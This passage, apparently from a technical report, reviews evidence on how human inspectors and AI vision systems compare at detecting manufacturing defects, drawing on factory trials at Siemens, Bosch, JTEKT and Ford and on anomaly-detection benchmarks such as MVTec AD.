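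"Error rate" can also mean misses, false rejects or both together. The combined rate depends on how many parts are defective. For the Sandia inspectors, it would be 25% on a batch that was half defective and 33% on one that was one-tenth defective. People who quote the figure often mean the share of defects missed, which fits both the industry average of 80% of defects caught and the panel's observation that inspectors in manufacturing miss defects much more often than they raise false alarms. The Sandia inspectors did the opposite.

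Error rates depend heavily on the difficulty of the task. For very simple accept-or-reject jobs, See and colleagues cite a minimum error rate of one in a thousand. At the other extreme, the panel cites detection rates of around 50% for liquid penetrant testing, in which a dye seeps into surface cracks and an inspector looks for the marks it leaves. A carmaker would therefore have to measure what its own paint inspectors miss, because the general figure could be far off.

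### Why people miss defects

Of the steps in an inspector's work, searching and deciding are the most complex, and Drury considers searching the one least likely to reach a high success rate. A simple model shows why. Suppose each glance at a panel has a 10% chance of landing on a small flaw, and the inspector doesn't remember which places the earlier glances covered. The chance of finding the flaw within n glances is 1 − 0.9ⁿ:

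| Glances | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 30 | 96% |

The first ten glances account for most of the detections, and the last ten add only eight points. Each extra glance is also another chance to mistake a harmless mark for a defect. This agrees with the advice in See and colleagues that too little time leads to misses and too much to false alarms. Drury's models combine search with the signal detection theory described in the previous section. Across 11 data sets, their predictions of detections and false alarms correlated with the real results at above 0.8 in all but one case.

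Inspection is harder when defects are rare. Drury writes that people become ineffective at detecting defects when only one item in a million is defective. Factories with such low rates instead look for early signs of trouble, such as a shift in the average of some measurement, which means that defects will become more common even if nobody has found one yet.

Inspectors' attention also fades over time, and See and colleagues cite a recommended limit of two hours for continuous inspection. The Sandia inspectors described their task as moderately demanding, mostly because of the mental effort, and said their daily work was harder. Similar problems affect people who label images for a network. In *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning*, Rožanec, Montini and colleagues (2023) report that labelling accuracy fell over time in their project's experiments, and they attribute the decline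 to fatigue.

Some errors come from unclear standards. A fold in the foil tabs could be acceptable or not depending on its size, so an inspector could see the fold and still make the wrong decision. See reviewed past cases at the weapons plants and found that the causes included procedures that were unclear or that inspectors had misread. Foundries have a similar problem. *A probabilistic model to estimate visual inspection error for metalcastings*, by Stallard, MacKenzie and Peters, reports that inspection of cast surfaces varies both when one person repeats it and when another person takes over. Foundries often respond by ordering extra finishing work, much of it unnecessary.

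Finally, some inspectors perform better than others, and nobody has found a good way to predict who will do well. See's literature review found no defect that every inspector detected, and found that an inspector's performance changes over time. Ann Speed, another member of the panel, has collected data from more than 1,000 airport security officers at 10 US airports. Differences between officers were often much larger than the effects the experiments were testing. Speed's team tested eyesight, reasoning and visual search, but none of these tests, alone or combined, explained more than 4% of the variation in accuracy. So when a machine is compared with a few inspectors, the result may depend a good deal on which inspectors take part.

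### People and machines on the same items

In a 1983 study, Drury and Sinclair compared unaided people with a fully automatic system at finding visual defects in roller bearings for jet engines, and found that neither was effective.

Comparisons with trained networks came much later. Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues (2019) believed that *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* contained the first published direct comparison between human inspectors and a machine-learning system in this kind of testing. The task was to find cracks in a stainless steel pipe weld from ultrasonic images, which show the echoes of sound sent into the metal. The weld contained three real cracks, 1.6, 4.0 and 8.6 mm deep. To produce as many test images as they wanted, the researchers used software to copy the cracks' echoes into clean stretches of weld, often weakening them to imitate smaller cracks.

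Three experienced inspectors and the network each judged the same 200 new images, 86 of them with cracks. The network found every crack and raised no false alarms. Such tests usually report the crack size that an inspector can be expected to find 90% of the time. That size was 2.7, 3.0 and 5.6 mm for the three inspectors, and 0.9 mm for the network. The inspector with the 5.6 mm result raised only two false alarms, fewer than the other two, so some of the difference between the inspectors may come from how readily each one reported a crack.

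Virkkunen and colleagues call the network's performance "superhuman". It was on these images, but the network had trained on 20,000 variations of the same three cracks, so the test showed that it could recognise three familiar cracks against new backgrounds. The formula for tests with no misses gives an upper limit on the escape rate of 3.4% if we count 86 separate cracks, and 63% if we count three. Virkkunen and colleagues acknowledge that a standard test would need 30 cracks, and that their network should not be expected to work as it stands on cracks in general.

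The result also depended on which inspectors took part. Two years earlier, nine people on an advanced ultrasonic inspection course had judged images made from the same three cracks. The best of them found cracks as small as 1 mm with fewer than 20 false calls, nearly as good as the network on crack size and much better than the three experienced inspectors. Networks have improved greatly since 2019, so the experiment is now mainly useful as a lesson in how to design such comparisons.

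In *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line*, Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built for drug manufacturing, which checks strips of five plastic vials filled with liquid. It is an anomaly detector trained only on good strips. A network compresses each part of the image and then redraws it. Because the network has learned to redraw only good vials, it redraws scratches and black spots poorly, and the system treats a large difference between the original and redrawn images as a defect. Bubbles in the liquid make this difficult because they move and look different every time.

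The machine had to do at least as well as the customer's human inspectors on the same Knapp test kit, a fixed set of products for comparing people with machines, in this case 141 defective and 120 good. It inspected each product ten times and passed on that product if it classified it correctly at least seven times. It passed on 96.4% of the products, with similar rates for good and defective ones, and took just under the half-second available for each strip.

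This is a good design for an acceptance test because the inspectors and the machine are tested on the same kit, the kit includes good products, and the engineers set the thresholds on other samples. But Ferrari and colleagues don't give the inspectors' score, so the result can't show how large the machine's advantage was, or whether it had one. The seven-out-of-ten rule can also hide misses. A defective product that the machine catches eight times in ten counts as a success, but a line that inspects each product once would miss two in ten like it. The rule made little difference here. When the engineers scored each pass separately, at slightly different thresholds, accuracy was 95.9%.

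Two other comparisons involve magnetic particle inspection, a common way to find cracks in steel. An inspector magnetises the part and coats it with fluorescent particles, which gather at cracks and glow under ultraviolet light. According to a 2022 symposium poster from Iowa State University, a network that analyses the results on castings outperforms the human operator, with an escape rate of 13%. This means it detects 87% of defects, only two percentage points more than the Sandia inspectors, who had a very different task.

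Müller, Finckbohner and colleagues (2022) compared thermal imaging with magnetic particle inspection, which they used as the reference. A robot heated 200 forged steel parts by induction and photographed them with a thermal camera, and trained software looked for cracks in the images. When only the large marks in the thermal images were counted, agreement between the two methods was 68% to 82%, depending on the type of part. A real crack that only the thermal camera found would lower that figure as much as a false alarm would.

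### Very few tests on cars

None of these tests used a painted body panel or a weld on a car. Published experiments in which inspectors and a camera judge the same car parts are very hard to find, even for paint and welds, two of the main jobs for automated inspection. For aircraft parts, *Comparative Analysis of Human Operators and Advanced Technologies in the Visual Inspection* compares human operators with image processing, AI software and 3D scanning on engine blades. Sundaram and Zeid offer a partial explanation for the  
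lack of car experiments. They write that most research on AI inspection tries to improve the network, and very few studies consider the factors that affect inspection in practice. Tests like Bosch's treat the results of the plant's normal quality procedure as correct and don't score human inspectors separately.

The results from pipes and vials are a poor substitute for a test of paint inspectors. In the ultrasonic test, people looked at images on a screen, which is close to how they would do the job. A paint inspector works on the car itself, using moving reflections and touch. A test using photographs would leave out much of that inspector's skill. In 2017, Drury wrote that human inspection in factories might eventually shrink to special tasks, and still gave the surface finish of cars as an example.

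Test sets may also overstate how well people inspect parts on a real line. Cracks appeared in 43% of the ultrasonic images, and 54% of the products in the Knapp kit were defective. Finding defects that often gives inspectors a reason to keep looking. They would probably miss a larger share of defects on a line where one part in a thousand is bad, while a network with a fixed threshold would score each image the same way in both settings.

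### Inspectors with machine help

Factories can use people and machines together, and the best arrangement depends on whether they miss the same defects. Suppose inspectors catch 80 of 100 defective panels and a camera catches 90. If the camera's 90 include all of the inspectors' 80, adding the inspectors catches no more defects. If the inspectors catch eight that the camera missed, the two together catch 98. The separate detection rates are the same in both cases, so only a test on the same panels can show which case applies. The combined system would also reject every good panel that either one rejected. In a 1993 study by Hou, Lin and Drury, cited by See and colleagues, combinations of people, sensors and computers typically did better than any one of them alone.

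One way to combine human and machine inspection is to let the machine clear the easy cases. *Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* (2023) reports on this approach for sensors in a particle detector at CERN, the European physics laboratory. The neural network found 97.46% of the images with anomalies and wrongly flagged 6.25% of the normal ones. It cleared about 85% of all images, and people looked only at the rest, which saved about ten minutes of work per sensor.

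Those figures imply that roughly a tenth of all the images had anomalies, compared with more than half of those the network passed on to people. Inspectors therefore see defects more often, which should help them stay alert. However, they never see the 2.5% of anomalous images that the network cleared, so even perfect inspectors could not raise the overall detection rate above 97.5%.

In other systems, a person still examines every part and the software gives advice. Magnetic particle inspection is an obvious candidate, because inspectors have to wear safety glasses and work in the dark with only an ultraviolet lamp for light. *Industrial Application of AI-Based Assistive Magnetic Particle Inspection* (Baumeyer, Chatoux and colleagues, 2024) describes AI developed to assist these inspectors.

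The best evidence on AI advice comes from a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked workers there to approve or reject 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defects such as missing or wrong components. The workers knew the products and had almost 14 years' experience on average. They had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per picture.

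An AI system gave each picture a quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told the workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect, and that the AI could make mistakes. Half the workers, chosen at random, saw only this score. The others also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks where the picture differs from a faultless board. Both groups saw the same scores, so any difference between their results came from the heatmap.

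| | Detection rate | False reject rate |
|---|---|---|
| Workers with the score only | 82.0% | 4.8% |
| Workers with score and heatmap | 93.0% | 0.4% |
| AI alone | 92.9% | 1.7% |

(The false reject rates follow from the detection rates and the "balanced accuracy", the average of the detection rate and the share of good boards passed.)

The heatmap raised the detection rate by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 18.4) without slowing the workers, who took about five seconds per picture in both groups. Because no group worked without AI, the results can't establish how much the score or the heatmap improved on ordinary inspection. The final sample was also small, at 48 workers, after six others ran out of time and the researchers excluded two who had approved every board.

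Workers with heatmaps detected almost the same share of defects as the AI alone, but they did not simply copy it. At the recommended cutoff, the AI missed two of the 28 defective boards and wrongly flagged three of the 172 good ones. The averages imply that the typical worker with heatmaps found both of the missed defects but approved about two other defective boards that the AI had flagged. The workers did better than the AI on good boards, wrongly rejecting fewer than one on average, compared with the AI's three.

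Workers who saw only the score did much worse than the AI. They rejected its advice on 6.5% of the pictures it had judged correctly, or about 13 pictures each, compared with about three for workers with heatmaps. A score alone gives a worker little to check. A heatmap shows where to look, so the worker is spared much of the search and can focus on deciding whether the marked spot is a defect. It can also reveal that a network is reacting to the background, which is one reason *Explainable AI-Driven Quality and Condition Monitoring in Smart Manufacturing* gives for using heatmaps.

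### Over-reliance and the move to supervision

People can misuse machine advice by rejecting it when it is right or accepting it when it is wrong. The Siemens workers who were given only a score mostly made the first error. The second, called over-reliance, is more worrying in a factory that keeps inspectors to catch the machine's mistakes.

Senoner and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether heatmaps help people catch an AI's mistakes. With heatmaps, the factory workers overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong judgments, against 86.4% with the score alone. But the AI made only five mistakes on the 200 pictures, so these percentages depend heavily on which five they were. The same paper tested 113 radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. The AI was weaker at this task and found only 71.4% of the X-rays with lesions. The radiologists found 90.4%, with or without heatmaps,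 so they were clearly not following it blindly. Yet those with heatmaps overruled 50.8% of its mistakes, compared with 57.7% for those without. A heatmap that marks the wrong spot, or marks nothing when there is a lesion, may make a mistake more convincing.

Rožanec and colleagues review wider research on people working with machines and note that people tend to shift responsibility for decisions onto the machine. They also warn that people who rely on it too much may fail to recognise the cases that need their own judgment. People often lose trust in a machine after it makes an error, particularly if it was acting on its own, although an adviser can regain that trust over time.

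When a camera takes over the whole inspection, the remaining person stops searching for defects and passively supervises the system. See and colleagues expect this to make lapses of attention worse, because the supervisor only watches for system faults and perhaps spot-checks decisions. Supervising a more accurate system is duller because mistakes are rarer. At ten seconds per part, an AI that makes one mistake in 40 decisions, as the one at Siemens did, makes a mistake about every seven minutes. If it made one in 1,000, the mistakes would be nearly three hours apart, which is longer than the recommended limit for continuous inspection. Quality Magazine (2026) also cautions that automated inspection can appear to run normally while reliability problems cause false rejects and inconsistent results.

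Rožanec and colleagues propose giving people a more active role. The system would decide the cases where its score is clear and send the uncertain ones to an inspector, with a heatmap as a hint. It would also mix in artificial images of known defects to check that the inspector was still paying attention, and a separate model would try to predict fatigue. The artificial images are clearly useful because they give the inspector something to find and let the factory keep measuring how many defects the inspector misses. Sending people only the uncertain cases looks less promising after the Sandia experiment, where a second look at doubtful parts brought no overall improvement. It also means that no inspector would see a defective part that the network confidently scores as good.

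## Tests of trained networks on familiar and unfamiliar parts

Engineers usually test an inspection network on parts from the same production line as its training images, with the same camera and lighting. Networks tend to do well on these familiar parts. Fewer tests change the lighting, the camera, the part or the kind of defect, and networks often score much lower on those tests.

### Results on four car parts

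In the best-documented test on car parts, from October 2026, Krishnaraj and Chopade ran Bosch's system on fuel injector needles. Two other reports cover steering racks, the toothed bars that turn a car's front wheels, at the Japanese supplier JTEKT. *Automation of Magnetic Particle Inspection Process* (Arai, Fusayasu and Sugihara, 2022) describes a system that looks for cracks in the racks, and *Development of AI Technology for Automated Visual Inspection* (Kano, Moreillon and colleagues, 2025) describes later work. *Deep Learning Model Explainability for Inspection Accuracy Improvement in the Automotive Industry* covers the exhaust welds at Faurecia. In *Deep learning algorithms for automatic part inspection in automotive manufacturing*, Toledo, Alcalá and Lopez-Lopez tested three networks on the welded washers in battery covers, using images from a supplier's line in Spain.

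| Part | Defective items tested | Defects missed | Good items rejected | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injector needles | 104 needles | 0% | 10.9% | The plant's normal quality procedure |
| Steering racks, 2022 | Not given | 0% | 1.9% | Racks cracked on purpose |
| Steering racks, 2025 | 932 images | 3.9% | About 5% | Cracks marked by hand |
| Exhaust welds | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
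| Battery covers | 9 covers | Unclear | Unclear | Holes labelled by hand |

Only the first row has everything needed to judge the result, so it is worth taking apart.

### How much of the Bosch result belongs to the network

Without the ten written rules, the Bosch station rejected any needle on which either network flagged anything in any image. It therefore rejected 57.6% of the good needles, too many for any plant to accept. The networks had still learned something, since rejecting 57.6% of needles at random would have caught only about 60 of the 104 defective ones.

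The large number of pictures explains much of this. If each picture of a good needle has a 2.4% chance of a false mark, the chance of at least one false mark in 36 pictures is 1 − 0.976³⁶, or 58%. Repetition also helps detection. The seat network finds only 37% of the marked flaws in single images, but it would miss a flaw visible from ten angles in all ten images only about 1% of the time (0.63¹⁰). Pictures of the same needle aren't independent, so both effects are probably smaller in practice.

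Krishnaraj and Chopade then switched on the ten written rules in three groups, one group at a time. The networks' outputs were the same in every version, and every version caught all 104 defective needles.

| Rules switched on | Good needles rejected (of 276) |
|---|---|
| None | 159 |
| Ignore tiny marks and marks outside the needle | 120 |
| Limit the number of acceptable marks | 114 |
| Judge each mark by its type, size and location | 40 |
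| All ten | 30 |

Most of the improvement came from the rules on type, size and location. The engineers took the limits from Bosch's quality standards, converted them from millimetres to pixels by photographing a calibration target, and didn't adjust them to suit the test.

The fall in false rejects from 57.6% to 10.9% therefore came from rules that people at Bosch had written for their own inspectors. Applying those rules still depends on the network to identify the type and size of each mark. The 100% detection rate came from the networks, the lamp and the 18 viewing angles together, and the test can't separate their effects.

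By the rule of three, the true escape rate could still be almost 3%, and the upper limit is higher for any one kind of defect. Krishnaraj and Chopade don't say how many of the 104 needles had each fault, and some faults are rare at Bosch. If ten had a damaged tip, the station could catch all ten and still miss 26% of such needles in future. The paper compares the station with human inspectors only on speed, reporting that the station took 27.3% less time per needle.

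### Steering racks: no misses, and no defects

JTEKT checks its racks by magnetic particle inspection. The glowing particles gather at cracks, but they also gather unevenly along the ridges of the rack's teeth, so a ridge can look like a crack. Arai and colleagues tried washing the particles off the ridges with a stronger flow of fluid. They also tried letting the particles settle evenly on every ridge, so that the false pattern would at least always look the same.

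The network did worse with cleaner pictures. When the ridges were washed clean, it missed 0.87% and wrongly rejected 5.33%, because the flow had also swept particles out of some cracks. With even ridges, it missed none and wrongly rejected 1.93%. As at Bosch, a large part of the result came from work outside the network.

JTEKT had too few cracked racks to train on, so its engineers altered the heat treatment to produce some and used software to generate pictures of the rarest kinds. They cut the photographs into small tiles, which gave them about 200,000 defect images from 580 racks.

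From February to April 2021, about 50,000 racks went through both the new machine and the normal manual inspection. None was defective, so the trial could measure false rejects but not misses. After some early trouble, false rejects stayed under 5%, a rate that would mean 2,500 good racks rejected. To check for misses, the engineers tested the machine on cracked racks they had prepared beforehand. It missed none, but they don't say how many they used.

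Arai and colleagues also calculate the miss rate by dividing the number of misses by all the racks inspected, whereas a detection rate would use only the defective ones. If one rack in 10,000 were cracked, a machine that missed every crack would have a miss rate of 0.01% by this definition. JTEKT's "0%" is still a real result for the prepared samples, but it can't be converted into a detection rate for production.

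The later JTEKT test is more informative because the network made mistakes. Kano and colleagues used 932 images with cracks and 1,667 without. They divided each image into 16 overlapping blocks and left out training blocks with a crack only at the edge. This cut misses from 6.8% to 3.9%, while false rejects rose by about one percentage point. The final version missed 5% of the small cracks near the centre of an image and 56% of those near an edge. JTEKT therefore overlapped the photographs, so that a crack at the edge of one appears near the middle of the next. Kano and colleagues report no missed defects since the system went into production, but again don't say how many defective racks there were.

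### Exhaust welds and battery covers

The Faurecia study reports only accuracy, which combines both kinds of error. The customer had asked for at least 97%. A standard network reached 97.5% and 96.5% on two of the four welds, but only 80.5% and 57.5% on the others. When the network passed one bad weld, a heatmap showed that it was responding to the wrong part of the picture. The researchers then measured how much of each heatmap was red and fed that share and the network's two scores into a second, simpler classifier. Accuracy rose to between 98.1% and 99.3% on all four welds.

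The jump from 57.5% to 99.3% is hard to attribute to the heatmap alone, because a second classifier can also correct a badly placed threshold. The researchers didn't test a second classifier that used the two scores without the heatmap. They also don't report how many welds were good or bad, and 98% accuracy would mean little if nearly all the welds were good.

The battery-cover study began with 63 covers, nine of them defective. Six cameras photographed each cover, and software cut the pictures into 1,080 images of good holes and 125 of defective ones. Rotating the defective images and changing their brightness and contrast produced 623 more. The test set had 341 images, but all the defects in training and testing came from the same nine covers. A network that caught all nine could still have a true escape rate as high as 28%, even if it had not been trained on images of those covers.

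The reported accuracies are also inconsistent. The abstract gives figures above 97% for the networks, but the test table has 92.4% for two of them and 98.8% for the third. The table also lists recall of 78.6% and 87.0%. Recall usually means the share of defects detected, but Toledo and colleagues count a good hole as the "positive" case, so here it would mean the share of good holes that pass. Some of the errors came from stickers and black paint on the holes, although the training images had included both. The supplier wanted a network because its existing software rejected too many good covers, but without that software's error rates, readers cannot tell whether the network is an improvement.

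### Why a change of light or camera matters

Dimmer light alone can cause a miss, as the made-up scratch from the first section shows. Under the original lamp, the scratched patch scored 0.88. If the lamp fades to half its brightness, every filter output halves, the sum before the logistic function falls from 2 to −1, and the score drops to 0.27. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so the system misses the scratch. A new part with a bright vertical seam would cause a false alarm, because this filter responds to a seam the same way it does to a scratch.

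Real networks have many more filters, and engineers often vary the brightness of the training images to make the networks more tolerant of such changes. But a network can only learn to ignore differences that appear in those images. Anomaly detectors are especially likely to mistake an unfamiliar difference for a defect, since they flag anything that differs from the good examples. In one of the failures that *MATCH* (2026) describes, the detector treated a kind of lighting absent from its training images as a defect, although the object's shape was plausible.

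A network may also have learned to rely on something irrelevant. The Faurecia study identified this danger from its heatmap of the missed weld. A network that relies on the wrong part of the picture can have high accuracy until it is given new data.

Written rules can fail too, for example when the camera moves. The Bosch rules allow marks of up to 28 by 28 pixels over much of the needle's seat. If moving the camera made everything look 20% larger, a harmless mark 25 pixels across would measure 30 pixels, and the station would reject the needle. The engineers would have to photograph the calibration target again and recalculate the limits.

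The early trouble at JTEKT was a distribution shift of this kind. False rejects rose as soon as the machine was on the line, even though the engineers had trained the network on six concentrations of fluid, because the fluid carrying the particles was in a different state from the fluid in the earlier tests. The engineers collected new images and retrained the network, and the false-reject rate came down.

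Changing the part caused less difficulty. Many racks in the trial had part numbers that weren't in the training set, and Arai and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy on them. They had prepared for this by stretching and rotating the training images to imitate other racks. But none of the 50,000 racks was defective, so the trial showed only that the network didn't reject more good racks of the new types. It might still miss more cracks in them.

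### MVTec AD and its harder successor

Researchers compare anomaly detectors on public datasets, which allow more systematic tests than a production line. The best known is MVTec AD, from 2019, which covers 15 kinds of object and surface, with 3,629 training images of defect-free items and 1,725 test images. The leading methods now differ by less than a percentage point on it, so Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues introduced a harder dataset in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (2025). It has more than 8,000 images of eight products, and includes transparent and overlapping objects and extremely small defects.

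*Reproducing INP-Former* (Liang and Osorio Rivera, November 2026) reports results for one leading method on both datasets. Like the system for vials in the previous section, INP-Former reconstructs each image as normal and flags whatever it can't reconstruct. The area under its ROC curve was 99.7% on MVTec AD and 63.4% on MVTec AD 2, where guessing would score 50%. If the bell-curve model holds, d′ fell from nearly 4 to about 0.5.

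Liang and Osorio Rivera had retrained the network on good examples of the new products, so the products weren't unfamiliar to it. But they are harder to inspect, the test includes changes in lighting, and the researchers used whole images, whereas they had cropped the edges off the old ones. The settings also mattered. INP-Former summarises each image in a number of "prototypes", and its developers recommend six. Six worked well on the older datasets, but a single prototype gave better results on MVTec AD 2.

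The dataset also allows a cleaner test of light. According to MVTec, the company behind it, one set of test images shows the products under the regular lighting and another shows the same scenes under varied lighting. Any difference between the two scores therefore comes from the light. Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026), in *SuperADD*, compare their own method with earlier ones on these two sets:

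| Method | Regular light | Varied light |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% |
| ISVL, best of the 2025 entries | 53.8% | 51.4% |
| SuperADD, 2026 | 57.4% | 54.4% |

These F1 scores are calculated by pixel, so they measure how closely the area a method marks matches the defect's true area, not how often the method detects a defect. A method that marks only half of every scratch would get a mediocre score but could still reject every scratched part.

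EfficientAD lost nearly half its score when the light changed. *SuperAD* (2025) reports a similar loss of 51% for another method, MSFlow, on a related measure. SuperADD lost only about 5%. Changing light has become a fairly small problem for the best methods on this benchmark, and the bigger problem is that scores are low even under regular light.

The average covers very different products. SuperADD scored 88% on fabric under regular light and 86% under varied light. It scored 12% on drinks cans under regular light and less than 1% under varied light. The method often missed thin scratches on cans and sheet metal and had trouble with missing pieces, such as a broken wall plug or an empty vial. Scratches and missing pieces are among the defects car inspectors look for most.

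Backgrounds also affect scores. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes a version of the old MVTec AD dataset that puts the same objects and defects on new backgrounds. Popular methods scored 1.7 to 16 percentage points lower on this version, and their ranking sometimes changed. A human inspector would ignore the background. Factories may be able to solve the problem simply, with a fixed backdrop or software that cuts out the object first.

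### Tests with images from car plants

Most public datasets show objects in near-ideal conditions, with defects that researchers made in a laboratory. The French car-parts supplier Valeo has published images from its own production. *Supervised Anomaly Detection for Complex Industrial Images* (Baitieva, Hurych and colleagues, 2024) describes 5,000 pictures of one product, 2,000 of which show real defects. These defects are of more than 20 kinds, while laboratory datasets typically have four or five.

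Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025) tested eight anomaly detectors on these images in *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, a second Valeo paper, written with Intel. They set each detector's threshold so that 2% of the bad parts got through, then counted how many good parts passed. The best detector passed 27.6% of the good parts and rejected the rest.

The detector with the highest area under the ROC curve, 88.0%, passed only 16.5% of good parts at that setting. A detector can therefore get a respectable score on the usual research measure and still reject enough good parts to stop a production line. Some of the detectors in this test score close to 100% on the old MVTec AD dataset.

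The test was hard for the detectors because all the images were only 256 pixels square, which can erase a small flaw, and because the detectors were trained only on good parts, although Valeo had plenty of defective ones. When the 2024 paper added a classifier that could learn from known defects, the area under the ROC curve was 2.1 points higher than with the best earlier method. The results on Valeo's images therefore show the weakness of detectors trained only on good parts more than they show the best a supplier could do with all its data.

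Renault made the AutoVI dataset with two parts suppliers, OPmobility and Continental, and the Université de technologie de Compiègne. The pictures come from working assembly lines, where the parts keep moving, the light varies and workers sometimes stand in front of the camera. The defects, which include missing screws and misplaced pipes, are realistic, but staff created all of them for the photographs and corrected them afterwards, as Carvalho, Durupt and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Automotive Visual Inspection Dataset (AutoVI)*. Renault's experts labelled the images. AutoVI began with six inspection tasks and now has 11, with 7,184 images.

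Carvalho, Lafou and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting visual anomalies in an industrial environment*, tested the leading methods on the first six tasks and found considerable room for improvement. France's research funding agency, ANR, describes the results as much lower than the same methods achieve on "perfect datasets" without blur or changes in light. *RGB Ensemble Strategies for Unsupervised Industrial Anomaly Detection on the AutoVI Dataset* (2026) reported that combining several detectors often located defects that each had missed alone. So the detectors have different weaknesses, and a plant could gain by running more than one if the line allows enough time.

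### What retraining costs

When a network's accuracy drops after a change, the usual remedy is to retrain it. JTEKT had to collect new images of cracked racks under the new conditions, retrain the network, and check it again on prepared samples. Computing is rarely the main expense in this process. Kano and colleagues write that a new part number can require rebuilding or retraining the network, and that accuracy can also decline gradually as the process changes. Few people on the factory floor could do this work, so JTEKT developed software that lets staff label images, train a network and put it into use without programming.

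Collecting images of defects is slow. A manager at Shenglong, a car-parts maker in Ningbo, China, said the same crack can disappear from the picture under different light or from another angle. The company has labelled tens of thousands of defect images and is gathering examples from as many extreme conditions as it can, according to Zhejiang Online's *宁波鄞州汽车零部件车间用算法解决生产线难题* (2026). The manager thinks one factory's data is still not enough. The local district has begun to pool data from several companies so that smaller ones don't have to start from nothing.

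*CAD 100K* (2026) describes a growing number of specialised models in car manufacturing, each built for one task and trained on a lot of data. Every added model increases the total data needed. The paper offers more than 100,000 images from seven areas of the car so that researchers can train one network for several tasks.

Retraining a network also means testing it again, because its filters change and an earlier result such as 104 catches out of 104 no longer applies. A plant that retrains every few months would need another set of defective parts, or new photographs of the old set, each time.

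### Setting up from a few good parts

Some newer systems avoid most of this work because they need no defect images or further training. *AnomalyDINO* (2025) does this with a single good part as its reference. Like the method in the first section, it stores a trained network's numbers for good parts and measures how far each new part is from them, but it compares them patch by patch. To inspect another product, an engineer only has to replace the stored patches.

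SuperADD works in this way, but uses all the defect-free training images for each product. Although it has no training stage, it beat the best entries of 2025, which relied largely on the trainable INP-Former. Roming and colleagues also randomly changed the brightness of the reference images by up to 20% to prepare the method for different lighting.

Companies have begun to sell similar products. Ubergizmo's *Factory AI That Learns From Good Parts, Not Defect Photos* (2026) reports on A.I.MATICS, whose system inspects small electronic parts. The company says the system needs only three to five good samples and that setting up a new product takes about four hours, down from 72. The article rightly raises the question of how many false alarms such a system produces, which the company's figures don't cover.

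False alarms are likely when a system has only a few reference parts. Suppose one good part in ten has a harmless polishing mark. The chance that none of five reference parts has one is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the system would then treat every polishing mark as a defect. With 50 reference parts, the chance is about 0.5%. A few examples may be enough for a moulded connector that always looks the same, but not for cast metal or fabric. *Kaputt* (2025) tested anomaly detectors on images from parcel logistics, where the items and their positions vary and good reference pictures are scarce. None got above 57% for the area under the ROC curve, which is close to guessing.

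Good parts alone aren't enough to choose the threshold. Roming and colleagues ran some spare images of good parts through the system and set the threshold somewhat above most of the resulting values. This keeps false alarms down but doesn't show how many defects will fall below the threshold. On one piece of sheet metal, the method detected a scratch, but the threshold was too high and excluded part of it. A plant that sets up a system in four hours will still need defective parts to measure its detection rate.

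### Narrowness as something to measure

These tests allow a more exact definition of a narrow system than the usual one, which is based on the job its makers had in mind. An engineer can keep the network and its threshold fixed, change one thing, and record how far the detection rate falls and the false reject rate rises. The system is narrow with respect to that change if either rate gets much worse. A second measure is how many new images, hours of work and defective parts for retesting are needed to restore the old rates.

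These tests show that a network can be narrow in some respects and not in others. JTEKT's network handled good racks of types it wasn't trained on, but not a change in the fluid. SuperADD works under new lighting on fabric but fails under it on cans. INP-Former handles all 15 categories of MVTec AD with one trained network, so a system doesn't have to be limited to a single product. But it needed retraining for the eight products of MVTec AD 2 and still did poorly on them.

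Part of this narrowness comes from the data. *Real-IAD Variety* (2026) argues that methods transfer badly because earlier datasets cover a small range of objects, and it provides almost 199,000 images of 160 kinds of object. The progress with lighting on MVTec AD 2 suggests that training on more varied data may produce detectors whose performance drops less when conditions change.

None of the reports on the systems used in car plants to inspect needles, racks, welds and battery covers gives both error rates before and after a deliberate change of lamp or camera. Krishnaraj and Chopade write that their system's performance depends on stable optical conditions, but they don't say how stable those conditions must be. Bosch could measure the effect of dimmer light by running the same 380 needles through the station again with the lamp turned down.

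## What carmakers report from their own plants

A carmaker with cameras on its lines inspects far more parts than any research team. It often learns later which parts were bad, from a test at the end of the line or a warranty claim. Very little of that information becomes public. Companies usually publish the number of inspections, the number of faults found or an accuracy figure. They seldom report how well the people who did the job before performed. Ford is the best-documented case.

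### Phones beside the assembly line

Ford's main system is the Mobile Artificial Intelligence Vision System, or MAIVS, which uses ordinary smartphones as cameras. It mostly checks assembly, meaning whether a part is present, right for that vehicle, and properly fitted. Ford began working with IBM in 2020 and now runs IBM's inspection software at 17 North American plants, according to a WardsAuto (2026) report on a talk by specialists from both companies.

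Each station first identifies the vehicle to determine which parts it should have. A phone then photographs the area of interest as the vehicle moves past. A network on the phone, trained on pictures of good and bad assemblies, returns a pass or a fail. If it fails an electrical connector, an operator pushes the connector fully into place, and a coach at the station closes the fault record and releases the vehicle. Ford can also stop the line.

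Catching a fault early saves money even if somebody would have caught it later. Jason Barger, who manages MAIVS at Ford, gave the example of a connector that isn't fully seated, which takes a second to fix at the station but can take several hours of heavy repair at the end of the line. The system could therefore pay for itself even if it found no defects that the final inspection would have missed.

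In an article about its Hangzhou plant in China, Ford (2026) says a station costs roughly 30,000 yuan and takes two weeks to set up, compared with 150,000 yuan and four months for a conventional industrial system. Low cost matters because assembly requires so many checks, with the Lincoln Nautilus alone coming in more than 300 configurations.

### What 400,000 flags can show

By 2026, MAIVS had made 150 million inspections at Ford's plants and flagged 400,000 quality issues that the company says a human worker may have missed. That is one such issue for every 375 inspections.

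The only comparison with people is the phrase "may have missed." Ford does not estimate how many of the 400,000 faults an operator or a later inspector would have found without the phone, and it does not report the number of escapes or false rejects.

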